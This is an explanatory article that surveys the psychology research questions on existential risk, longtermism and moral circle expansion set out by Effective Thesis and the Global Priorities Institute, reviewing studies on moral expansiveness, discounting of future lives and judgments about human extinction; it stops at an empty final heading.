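# Psychology research questions on existential risk and moral concern: the Effective Thesis and Global Priorities Institute lists

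## What do the two lists ask psychologists to study, and why?

Psychological research on existential risk and moral concern covers how people think about human extinction, future generations, and beings that most people give little moral thought, such as insects or machines that might one day have feelings. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering morally. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, connects the two ideas. Longtermists want people to care about future beings, and therefore about disasters that would prevent those beings from existing.

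Two organisations have published lists of questions they would like psychologists to study. Effective Thesis is a non-profit that steers students towards thesis topics it considers important. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, published its psychology agenda in November 2024, eight months before it closed. Some questions appear word for word on both lists.

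### How Effective Thesis picks a topic

David Janku founded Effective Thesis, which has been active since 2017. It focuses on theses mostly because students spend so much time on them. It estimates that a bachelor's or master's student spends 300 to 600 hours on a thesis and that a doctoral student may spend more than 6,000, so helping them choose better topics could redirect a lot of work with few resources. The organisation says it has supported more than 2,000 students and coached over 500. Its 2026 calendar lists three cohorts of an eight-week course for students still choosing between topics, and fellowships of about three months with a mentor or partner organisation.

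The approach comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Effective Thesis counts the wellbeing of any being, whatever its species or location and whether or not it exists yet, and compares problems on three criteria. Importance is the total gain in welfare, now and later, from solving the problem. For an event that may never happen, the gain is proportional to the event's probability, so a disaster with a 1% chance counts for 1% as much as a certain one. Neglectedness is how much an extra researcher would add, which is usually more where few people work. Tractability is whether more research would lead to progress.

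These criteria almost guarantee that existential risk scores high. If future people count as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them, even a small probability of extinction means an enormous expected loss. Someone who rejects either premise will rank the topics differently, and Effective Thesis invites such students to choose whichever of its areas fits their values. It also advises undergraduates and master's students to put building research skills ahead of producing new findings.

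### The profiles for psychology students

Effective Thesis' guide *Psychology*, last updated on 31 May 2023, lists eighteen research directions. Many, such as chronic pain, charitable giving and contraception for wild animals, have little to do with the far future. Two directly concern existential risk and moral circles, and each has a short profile with reasons to study it, reading and suggested questions.

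Maximilian Maier, then a doctoral student at University College London, created Effective Thesis' *Attitudes to existential risk and longtermism* in October 2022. He argues that human psychology is a bottleneck for every effort to reduce existential risk, and that few studies have directly examined how people reason about it. He also thinks the topic is tractable because psychologists can borrow from established work. Students could test whether people deliberately avoid information about such risks. They could also adapt remedies for scope insensitivity, the tendency to value helping many beings little more than helping few, or extend games in which players decide how much of a shared resource to leave for a later generation. Climate psychology might offer ways to raise awareness, though Maier adds that a recent meta-analysis suggests small effects. This somewhat weakens the case for tractability,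 since borrowed methods may have weak effects here too.

Effective Thesis' *Moral circle expansion*, from September 2022, is for students of psychology, history and sociology. It notes that campaigners against slavery and for the rights of women and animals all tried to extend moral concern to more beings. It argues that knowing how such changes happen, and whether they last, could matter for beings that people now overlook. The suggested questions are largely historical: whether moral concern has really widened over time, whether values are changing faster, what caused reversals, and whether moral philosophy played any part.

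### Where the questions came from, and what is left of them

Maier's suggestions include three sets of questions from the agenda "Psychology for Effectively Improving the Future". They concern how people think about risks that could permanently curtail humanity's future, dangerous emerging technologies, and extinction itself. All three sets appear unchanged in section 9.1 of the Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024). Effective Thesis' *Longtermism*, a profile from December 2022, includes six questions about happiness from the agenda of the Effective Altruism Psychology Lab, a research group in New York. The same six questions appear in section 8.1 of the GPI agenda.

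The lab's agenda and GPI's also share researchers. Morrissey's advertisement for jobs at the lab names Joshua Lewis, Lucius Caviola and Matti Wilks as the researchers new staff would work with, and links to an agenda for the lab's work. GPI's document has seven main authors, including all three. GPI's agenda therefore seems to have developed from the lab's, which is probably the text Maier cites by title. This is an inference from shared wording and authors, not a documented history, but the timing fits. In the discussion under the Global Priorities Institute (2024) announcement, the institute's outgoing director wrote that work on the new agendas began when she arrived, almost two years earlier. That would be around the turn of 2023, after Maier had quoted the questions.

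If the inference is right, a question that appears on both lists has the backing of only one group of researchers. The same group has also produced much of the evidence. Caviola is an author of all nineteen psychology publications in the Global Priorities Institute's account of its own history. This is to be expected from a small psychology team, but it makes replication by outsiders more valuable.

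GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and left its agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology for others to continue. Effective Thesis has meanwhile cut material from its own site. Its current guide, *Psychology and Cognitive Sciences*, has kept the introduction but no longer includes the eighteen directions. The newer version of Maier's profile, *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, still has the rationale and the list of researchers, but not the thesis ideas. The newer *Longtermism* profile no longer has its research questions, while *Moral Circle Expansion* still includes the case for studying the topic. A student visiting the site today will find the argument for studying attitudes to extinction but will need GPI's document for the questions.

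### What GPI's agenda contains

The agenda consists almost entirely of questions, in nine areas:

- morality
- rationality, judgment and cognitive biases
- individual differences
- development from childhood
- differences between cultures
- history, evolution and anthropology
- policy and institutions
- future wellbeing
- specific causes, among them AI, pandemics, nuclear war and authoritarianism

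The areas overlap on purpose because some are topics and others are approaches. For example, a study of how children come to value future people belongs under both morality and development. The table gives one question for each of the five subjects most relevant to existential risk and moral concern.

| Subject | Section | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Moral circles | 1.1 | "Whose wellbeing do people value and who do people grant moral status to?" |
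| Longtermist attitudes | 1.1 | "How does temporal discounting bias affect moral consideration for future people?" |
| Extinction | 9.1 | "Do people find human extinction good or bad, and why?" |
| Population ethics | 1.1 | "Are people's population-ethical views closer to totalism or averagism?" |
| Advanced AI | 9.2 | "How concerned are AI researchers about risks from uncontrolled AGI, and why?" |

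Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it occurs. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist or in who exists. Totalists rank populations by their total wellbeing, while averagists rank them by their average wellbeing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most mental tasks.

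GPI's team looks to psychologists because, it claims, many turning points in humanity's future will depend on human decisions, such as whether to build a dangerous technology or prepare for a pandemic. It describes three ways psychological research could help. First, it could inform decision-makers. A survey of attitudes towards future people, for instance, could show which policies are politically feasible. Second, it could raise public awareness, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research did when their findings on cognitive biases became widely known and weakened the case for policies that assume rational actors. Third, it could produce practical tools, such as training that alerts scientists to catastrophes their own work could cause, or aids for weighing very small probabilities.

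Under the Global Priorities Institute's announcement, a commenter called jackva disputed the starting claim, arguing that institutions, politics and economics explain most of the variation in how such decisions turn out. He thought a programme to understand them would recruit historians and political scientists, and that psychology and behavioural science might make up 5 to 20% of it. Caviola replied that values and beliefs shape how people act within institutions, but agreed that his was only one angle, so their positions are fairly close. The descriptive questions are still useful if jackva is right, because it helps to know what people think about extinction whoever decides. But his objection is a reason not to expect much change in policy from changing individual minds. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought it more urgent to improve the judgement of AI systems than that of humans. This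 applies more to the agenda's sections on reasoning and forecasting than to those on values.

### From a listed question to a thesis

GPI's team expected that workable studies would test narrower hypotheses than any on the list. For example, both lists include the question of whether people underappreciate the importance of reducing risks to humanity's future. No experiment could settle this as written, because "underappreciate" implies a correct amount of appreciation. A student has to test a claim about causes instead, such as that people give this work low priority partly because they have not considered how many future lives are at stake.

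A suitable method is a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups judge different versions of a short scenario. Every participant reads that a government must divide a fixed sum between treating sick people now and lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all humans. The first group then reads a neutral passage about how the two programmes work. The second reads a passage of the same length explaining that 100 billion people could live in the future if humanity survives. The third reads the same explanation with the number changed to 100 trillion, an estimate by the website Our World in Data that Effective Thesis quotes to students. The estimate assumes that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, with a stable population of 11 billion. The researchers measure the percentage of the money that each participant gives to preventing the catastrophe.

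Random assignment spreads older, more religious or more anxious people roughly evenly across the three groups, so if the averages differ by more than chance would produce, the passages are the likely cause. The hypothesis predicts that the averages rise from the first group to the third. If they instead came out at 30%, 38% and 38% (invented figures), mentioning future people would have changed how participants allocated the money, but a thousandfold change in the number of future people would have had no effect. This is the pattern expected from scope insensitivity. If all three averages stayed near 30%, either the hypothesis is wrong or participants did not believe the passages, so the student should also ask participants how many future people they expect.

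Detecting the small effects Maier warns about would require a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about 390 people in each group, which means nearly 1,200 in total for this design. A difference of half a standard deviation would require only 63 per group.

A clear rise would show that this information, in this wording, changes hypothetical allocations in this sample. It would take further studies to find out whether the change lasts a week, or holds when participants have to give up their own money. The listed question would still be open, because whether 30% is too little depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which is an empirical matter, and on how much future lives count, which no average of participants' answers can establish.

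### Describing values and promoting them

The problem with "underappreciate" is one example of a broader complaint that the agenda mixes describing people's values with promoting certain ones. GPI's team is open about doing both. Section 1.1 is about understanding values. Section 1.2 starts with how to "foster values conducive to effectively improving the future", then covers how to expand people's moral circles and which messages work best.

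Separate headings would largely meet the complaint if the separation were consistent, but it is only partial. The descriptive section includes a question about the psychological "obstacles" to caring about the long-term future, as if caring were the natural state. Temporal discounting is described as a bias in the question in the table above, although the follow-up question allows that people may discount for moral reasons. In section 9.2, a question about how worried AI researchers are is followed shortly by one about how to raise their awareness. Effective Thesis includes the preferred direction in the title of its profile, moral circle *expansion*.

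A defender can answer that applied research often has a declared aim. GPI's team mentions anti-smoking campaigns as something to learn from, and a study of what makes people quit is no worse because the researchers want them to. This seems right as a point about method. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) presented people with arguments for longtermism in texts and videos, and found effects on beliefs, policy support and donations. Their analysis suggests that the arguments affected the other outcomes by changing longtermist beliefs. A reader who thinks longtermism is false can accept all of this without agreeing that the outcomes are "favorable", as Syropoulos and colleagues call them.

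The comparison with smoking fails here because hardly anyone disputes that lung cancer is bad, whereas longtermism is a contested moral view. Unsound arguments can also persuade people. A useful check would be to run the same kind of experiment with the best case against longtermism. If opinions moved just as far the other way, the original result would be better evidence of the power of a well-made video than of the merits of the argument.

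In the passage on public awareness, GPI's team writes that support for the policies its field recommends could grow as people learn which errors of judgement lead to catastrophes, but could also decline as they learn how often humans go wrong when they try to improve the future. So the team accepts that honest findings may hurt its own cause. But this concession is about errors in pursuing the goal, and someone might reject the goal without having made any error. The introduction to the morality section leaves some room for that person, since it says that knowledge of ordinary moral psychology could inform the theoretical debates as well as the campaigning. The survey data cannot settle how much a widely held intuition should count in those debates, because that is a philosophical question.

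## What leads people to care about animals, AI systems and future generations?

Most people will say yes if asked whether they care about animals, so it is more useful to ask how much they care about a chicken compared with a cousin or a murderer. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, built a questionnaire for this purpose, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. It measures moral expansiveness, which is how wide a person's moral circle is.

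### How the Moral Expansiveness Scale works

Respondents sort 30 entities into four zones. The list has three examples each of family and friends, the respondent's own group, outgroups, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, higher-sentience animals, lower-sentience animals, plants, and the environment. An entity scores 3 if the respondent puts it in the inner circle, for entities whose welfare they feel a personal duty to ensure. It scores 2 in the outer circle, where they feel much less duty, 1 at the fringes, and 0 outside the moral boundary, where concern would seem "extreme or nonsensical". The total runs from 0 to 90.

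The total combines how many entities a person cares about with how much they care, so very different people can get the same score. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45. Someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 at the fringes also scores 45, but excludes nothing and feels no strong duty to anyone, including family.

The first sample, of 117 Americans, had an average score of 44. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by the other human groups, more sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals and plants, with villains last. People can't be going by the capacity to suffer alone, since murderers feel pain as much as other people do, and environmental entities such as coral reefs outranked animals such as chickens. Crimston and colleagues also asked 91 people how much fear and pain each entity could feel. Those who gave higher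 ratings overall tended to have wider moral circles, but the correlation was only 0.30. Empathy, identification with all humanity and a sense of connection to nature had similarly modest correlations with the score. Circumstances may matter too. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which compares 36 countries, links smaller circles to low trust in other people and to a perception of high economic inequality. These correlations suggest possible causes but don't establish any.

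High scorers were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental goals ahead of national ones, and said they would be more likely to donate a kidney to someone outside their family. In another study, participants imagined a dictator who would spare a threatened group if they gave up their own lives. The groups ranged from the people of their home town to ants. The score predicted willingness to make this sacrifice even after Crimston and colleagues controlled for seventeen other measures, including empathy and religiosity.

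People can say in a questionnaire that they would die for ants without having to make any sacrifice. The one test of real behaviour involved 89 psychology students in Australia, who could write a letter supporting legal personhood for a chimpanzee called Tommy. The odds of writing were about 6% higher for each extra point on the scale, with a confidence interval from no effect to 11%.

### Does concern for distant beings come at the expense of close ones?

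Graham (2017) notes that most people may share two intuitions: that they should care more about those close to them, and that they should extend their concern as far as they can. The Moral Expansiveness Scale lets respondents avoid choosing between the two, because they can put everyone in the inner circle. PsyPost describes a US study in which people who rated outgroups highly also tended to rate their relatives highly. The paper, *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), covers three studies with about 5,100 participants, and in every ideological group people gave the most concern to their own ingroup. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) had found that liberals direct compassion towards broader groups than conservatives do. Together, these findings suggest that liberals have wider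 moral circles but still care most about their own ingroup.

Time and money are limited, however, so a fixed budget is a fairer test. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) gave 791 Americans 100 points of moral concern to divide among twelve entities. Participants with strong and even concern for all future generations gave close others 61 points on average, compared with 70 from everyone else. On the unlimited scale, the two groups had hardly differed in their concern for close others. When people have to choose, then, wider concern does leave less for family and friends, but the reduction is modest and close others still get most of the points.

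### Can training widen the circle?

*A Brief Compassion Focused Therapy Intervention Can Increase Moral Expansiveness* (Kirby, Hoang and Crimston, 2024) reports the first experiment to raise scores on the scale. The researchers randomly assigned 102 parents, 87 of them women, to a two-hour seminar or a waiting list. The seminar covered breathing, mindfulness and exercises in imagining oneself as a deeply compassionate person, but included nothing on morality. Attendees then had two weeks to practise with recordings.

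After those two weeks, the trained group's average had risen from 55.5 to 61.0, while the waiting list's had fallen from 56.9 to 55.6. Kirby, Hoang and Crimston report an effect size of 0.11, with an interval from 0 to 0.31, on a measure where 0.2 counts as small. The figure depends a good deal on the formula. Dividing the 6.8-point difference between the two groups' changes by the standard deviation at the start, which is closer to the usual method, gives about 0.4.

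Compared with the waiting list, the trained parents became more concerned about family and about revered people such as charity workers, but not reliably about outgroups, animals or plants. This looks more like deeper concern for beings already near the centre of the moral circle than a widening of it. Three months after the seminar, the trained group averaged 74.3, and concern had risen in all ten categories. But the researchers had no follow-up data from the waiting list, so nobody knows how much of that rise the training caused. Kirby also taught the seminars himself, and parents who had just taken a compassion course could easily guess which answers their teacher hoped for. The parents whose compassion increased most did not end up with the widest circles, which fits poorly with the theory behind the training.

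Effective Thesis mentions small effects in climate psychology, which give little reason to expect larger effects from other methods. Larger changes are still possible over a lifetime or over centuries.

### Has the circle widened over history?

The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), argues that altruism once stopped at family and tribe, later extended to nation and race, and is now beginning to include all humans. He attributes much of this expansion to reason, which lets people see that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. Crimston and colleagues add recent examples of concern extending beyond humans, such as Spain's 2008 steps towards basic rights for great apes and New Zealand's 2012 recognition of the Whanganui River as a legal person.

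Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that this history includes cases where moral concern grew but excludes, by definition, those where it shrank. Gods, spirits and ancestors once had enormous claims on people but have almost none in secular societies today. Branwen's other examples include graves, fetuses and prisoners.

Singer's defenders can reply that gods do not exist, so people who stopped making sacrifices to them were correcting a factual mistake, not withdrawing concern from anyone. This reply works for gods, but it is weaker for the wishes of the dead and fails for prisoners, who do exist. Even the river is an ambiguous case, because Māori communities along the Whanganui regarded it as an ancestor long before any court or parliament acted on that view. The moral circle has clearly widened to include some beings, such as enslaved people and women.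 Whether it has widened overall depends on which beings are counted, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting how people will treat insects or machines.

Research on children also challenges a similar idea about individuals, that they start by caring for their family and learn to care about strangers. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which children judge who has to help someone in need. In one, five- to ten-year-olds in five countries heard about a hungry or injured child and a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. The youngest children in every country thought that every bystander had to help. Older children in the United States and Germany increasingly limited the duty to parents, while those in India and Japan mostly kept the broader view, and those in Uganda held it even more strongly than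 the younger ones. Some studies in the review found the same narrowing with age for people far away and for animals. These are judgements about duty, and behaviour can change in the opposite direction, since older children are more likely than younger ones to give their own stickers to strangers. Still, the differences between countries suggest that culture strongly influences how widely adults extend their moral concern, and that better reasoning does not widen it by itself.

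### Do people think AI systems could have experiences?

People who disagree about the moral status of AI may actually disagree about whether AI systems have subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults. Both groups thought it unlikely that current systems have subjective experience, but more likely than not that some will by the end of the century. Both also supported developers putting safeguards in place now.

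Both groups agreed that AI systems with experiences should have moral responsibilities and that people should hold them to account. This answer is harder to interpret, because a newborn baby has experiences but no responsibilities. Crimston and colleagues describe earlier research which found that people grant rights to beings they think can feel, and assign responsibility to beings they think can plan and control themselves. Respondents may have pictured an AI system with both abilities, in which case we can learn little from their answers about a system that can suffer but not deliberate.

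It is also unclear how much support would remain if safeguards had real drawbacks, such as making a product slower or more expensive. The answers predate the models of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. The Moral Expansiveness Scale has no category for AI, and the Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question whether people with wide moral circles also value AI that could become sentient.

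### How much do people care about future generations?

The original scale also leaves out future people. *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) presents a separate questionnaire that measures agreement with three ideas from longtermist books: that people today should keep future people in mind, that they have a responsibility to protect them, and that present actions can make a difference. The team started with statements based on the books, added others with the help of ChatGPT, and kept the seven that worked best statistically. One of the seven is "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time."

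In the final version of the questionnaire, respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Average agreement falls with each later period. The published version renames the questionnaire the Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Inventory. In it, Syropoulos and colleagues identify respondents who score at least 75 for every period. This group makes up between 17% and 23% of respondents, depending on the sample and the exact cut-off.

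To test whether the scale measured more than a general habit of thinking ahead, the researchers controlled for how connected people feel to their future selves, how much they consider consequences, and how much they want to leave a legacy. Scores still predicted impartial concern for strangers and interest in longtermism. In another sample, they predicted moral concern for future generations after controls for time perspective and a sense of duty to contribute to society. This held even when participants had only 100 points of concern to give.

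*Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) used the scale to examine the complaint that longtermists neglect people alive today. Across six studies with 4,032 participants, high scorers expressed more concern than others for present generations, outgroups and nature. Some of this difference could come from people who rate everything highly. The 100-point task helps check for this because giving more points to one group leaves fewer for the rest. In that task, high scorers gave fewer points to close others.

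A bigger problem, which Syropoulos, Law and Young acknowledge, is that none of the seven statements involves a trade-off. It is hard to disagree with "It is important to consider the long-term consequences of our actions and decisions." In one sample, 63% called themselves longtermists after reading a short description, but this probably had more to do with the description than with the public's views.

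In The Conversation (2026), Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos describe showing US adults a list of the next 50 generations, at 25 years each, and asking how many belong in their moral circle. The average was about 28 generations, or 700 years. It fell to about 16 when the question was how many generations society should consider in its decisions. A separate group guessed what the average American would answer and underestimated both averages, at 21 and 13. Since the list stopped at 50, the average of 28 may combine people who ticked every generation with people who ticked only a few.

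### Why do people discount future lives?

Economists usually express temporal discounting by giving a benefit that arrives in t years a present weight of 1/(1+r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3% a year, a life in a century has a weight of 1/1.03^100, or about 1/19, so one life now weighs as much as about 19 lives then. At 2%, one life now weighs as much as about 7. Over 700 years at 3%, it weighs as much as nearly a billion, so respondents who include the 28th generation in their moral circle either do not discount like this or mean very little by "concern".

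Two people can arrive at a weight of 1/19 for different reasons. One has a pure time preference, meaning she would count a life less because it is later, even if she were certain of saving it. The other values later lives as much as present ones but doubts that help will reach anyone. Humanity may be extinct by then, the programme may have failed, or new technology may have solved the problem. To reach 1/19 through doubt alone, he would have to think the help had about a 95% chance of achieving nothing. If his only worry were a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, he would give a life a century from now about 90% of the weight of a life today.

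Longtermists accept the reasoning of someone who discounts the future because it is uncertain, though they may dispute the probabilities. A pure time preference directly contradicts their view. GPI's follow-up question on discounting depends on this difference.

The evidence does not settle whether people value future lives less than present ones. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked Americans to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later. The typical respondent valued one life today as much as roughly 45 lives a century from now. Some respondents explained that progress would provide other ways to save future people, a reason that doesn't imply they valued those people less. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick showed that answers vary greatly with the form of the question, and that some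 forms produce almost no discounting of future lives.

An early experiment by Syropoulos and colleagues fits Frederick's result. They randomised which period people rated first. On a seven-point scale, average concern was 6.10 among those who started with 100 years and 6.05 among those who started with 10,000 years, a difference well within chance. Concern fell with distance only when the same people rated several periods. Near-maximum ratings may have hidden a real difference between the groups, or people may discount the far future mainly when they compare it with something nearer. In the same data, people who thought humanity was doomed whatever anyone did expressed somewhat less concern for future generations, which is weak evidence that doubt about success plays a part. A cleaner test would state the chance of success at both dates, check that participants believed it, and measure how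 much discounting remained.

### What happens when concern has a cost?

Syropoulos and colleagues also tested whether people who scored high on the questionnaire would do a tedious task to help future generations. The 1,197 participants searched pages of two-digit numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each completed page earned between 10 and 30 cents for a charity that protects future generations. Participants with strong concern spread evenly across all generations completed an average of 3.25 of 12 possible pages, while the others completed 2.08. Questionnaire scores predicted effort only weakly, explaining about 4% of the variation.

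*Cooperating with the Future* (2014), by Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues, used an "intergenerational goods game" in which players can take money at the expense of later ones. Each generation of five players shares a pool of 100 units. Each player can take up to 20 and gains nothing by taking less. If the five take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation, who are strangers to them. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing.

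When players decided individually, they almost always exhausted the pool within a few generations, and often in the first. Most players were not greedy, but a minority took far more than their sustainable share of 10. One player can be enough to exhaust the pool. If four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which exceeds the sustainable limit of 50.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. Suppose the proposals are 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20. If each player took what they proposed, the total would be 70 and the pool would be destroyed. Under the voting rule, each player gets 10, the total is exactly 50, and the pool survives. Voting groups consistently preserved the pool. The rule let the majority restrain the minority and reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did. This reassurance may matter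 outside the laboratory, because Americans underestimate how much their fellow citizens care about future generations.

Voting worked only if it bound everyone. If three players are held to 10 and the other two take 20 each, the total is 70 again. The game supports jackva's objection to GPI's agenda, that institutions explain more than individual minds do, because Hauser and colleagues preserved the pool by changing a rule, not the players' values. But individual values still matter, because a median vote protects later generations only when at least three of the five players already want to leave them something.

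## Do people think extinction is uniquely bad, and do they value a larger future population?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, and he expected most people to disagree. Philosophers often discussed this prediction, but nobody had tested it, as Stefan Schubert explains in the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in a research paper with the same title.

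They changed the outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The lower figure of 80% makes humanity's recovery more plausible. They call extinction uniquely bad if the step from 80% to 100% is worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion, so on deaths alone the first is four times as bad. But if the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover and have F descendants, the second step, extinction, also prevents those lives, and it becomes the larger loss once F exceeds 4.8 billion. At current birth rates, that many people are born in about 35 years. If F is 100 trillion, the estimate that Effective Thesis quotes, the second loss is over 15,000 times as large as the first.

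This reasoning depends heavily on whether the survivors recover. If they recover with probability p, the expected loss is 6.4 billion + (1 − p)F lives in the first step and 1.6 billion + pF in the second. When p is below one half, the first loss is larger however big F is. A longtermist who expected the survivors to die out would therefore give the same answer as someone who gave no thought to the future.

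### What changes people's answers

In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. In the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the comparison. The first was the plain version. In the second, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, and in the third, it made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and the fifth described a long, utopian future for humanity if it survived. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and tried two of the versions on Oxford students and on people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

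| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction about the public was right. The percentages exclude people who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order (17% of the British control group). Including everyone lowers the British figures to 19% for the plain version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the utopia, but the pattern remains.

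Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterilisation versions to test whether people focus on the immediate victims. Both versions give people less human death to think about, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the US, the effect of sterilisation was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.059). A simpler explanation for the zebra result is that many people value zebras mainly as a species.

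In both countries, the reminder led more people to find extinction uniquely bad, so some participants had probably not thought about the long term. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still did not find it uniquely bad. The utopian version had the largest effect, which Schubert and colleagues attribute to the quality of the future it describes. But in that version humanity is also certain to recover from the 80% catastrophe, whereas in the reminder recovery is only possible. That difference alone could reverse the answer for anyone who counts future people. Testing a version with certain recovery and an ordinary future would separate the two explanations and make a good thesis project.

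The 86% comes from only 28 people, whom the researchers selected because they cared about existential risk. It is good evidence that the question measures something relevant to that concern, but it can't show that judging extinction uniquely bad led them to care.

### One priority among several

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 2,147 people in five studies, four in the US and one in China. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% in the US and 15% in China, though the two samples did not differ significantly. Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the US and 40% in China, and between 20% and 22% in two later American control groups.

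These answers are hard to reconcile with others from the same people. In the first US sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third must have done both.

Results also differ between surveys. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether funding work to prevent extinction was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was about +1.4 on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues asked about five issues separately in two studies in 2023, and the control groups averaged +0.5 in January and −0.7 in March. When participants ranked eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law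 and order.

People may rank the survival of humanity above "other areas" in general but below hospitals in particular. This can't explain the gap between the two 2023 studies, which used almost the same question. Participants in March estimated the probability of extinction before choosing priorities, while those in January did not, so question order may matter. None of these results alone reliably shows how much of a budget the public would spend on preventing extinction.

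A threshold of 30% is hard to defend by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. But sensible priorities also depend on how much the money would lower the risk, which the threshold question leaves out. In the first US sample, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but that figure includes anyone who thought it could do so only slightly.

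High thresholds could also come from scope insensitivity. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known study in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. One remedy is to ask about a smaller case first. Coleman and colleagues asked half of 1,000 participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority, and then asked the same about humanity. The median threshold for humanity fell from 20% to 9.5%. This drop is large but far from proportional to the difference in population. Someone who chose 50% for the city and cared only about expected deaths would choose about 0.006% for humanity, which has 8,000 times as many people.

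The lower threshold made no detectable difference to how participants prioritised extinction against the five other issues. Training in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes also made no detectable difference, although 85% of the trained participants got at least two of three practice problems right. The training unintentionally lowered estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate was 5% among trained participants and 12% among the others, so more of the trained group thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority.

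Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. However, Syropoulos, Law and Young shifted policy support and donations using moral arguments for longtermism. Perhaps priorities respond more to reasons for caring about future people than to instruction in multiplication.

### Expecting the end of the world

Religious and secular ideas about the apocalypse may also affect how people respond to these risks. Matthew Billet and colleagues developed the End of World Beliefs Scale in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse...* (2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or non-religious. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

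This is consistent with the median estimate of 5% for extinction. Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so the proportion may differ in the country as a whole.

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* lists the scale's five beliefs as how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will, how much control one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then answered questions about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Some questions measured support for extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget, according to Petrova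 (2026) in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*.

People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against them. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but were also more willing to support extreme action. These correlations held after controls for conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. According to UBC Psychology, Canadians think about the end of the world in similar ways, but the team did not test how these beliefs relate to Canadians' views of global risks.

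Billet takes the results as evidence that people who expect the world to end soon still care deeply about the future. This slightly overstates the results, because anyone who expects a catastrophe in their own lifetime has a selfish reason to want it stopped.

### Totals and averages

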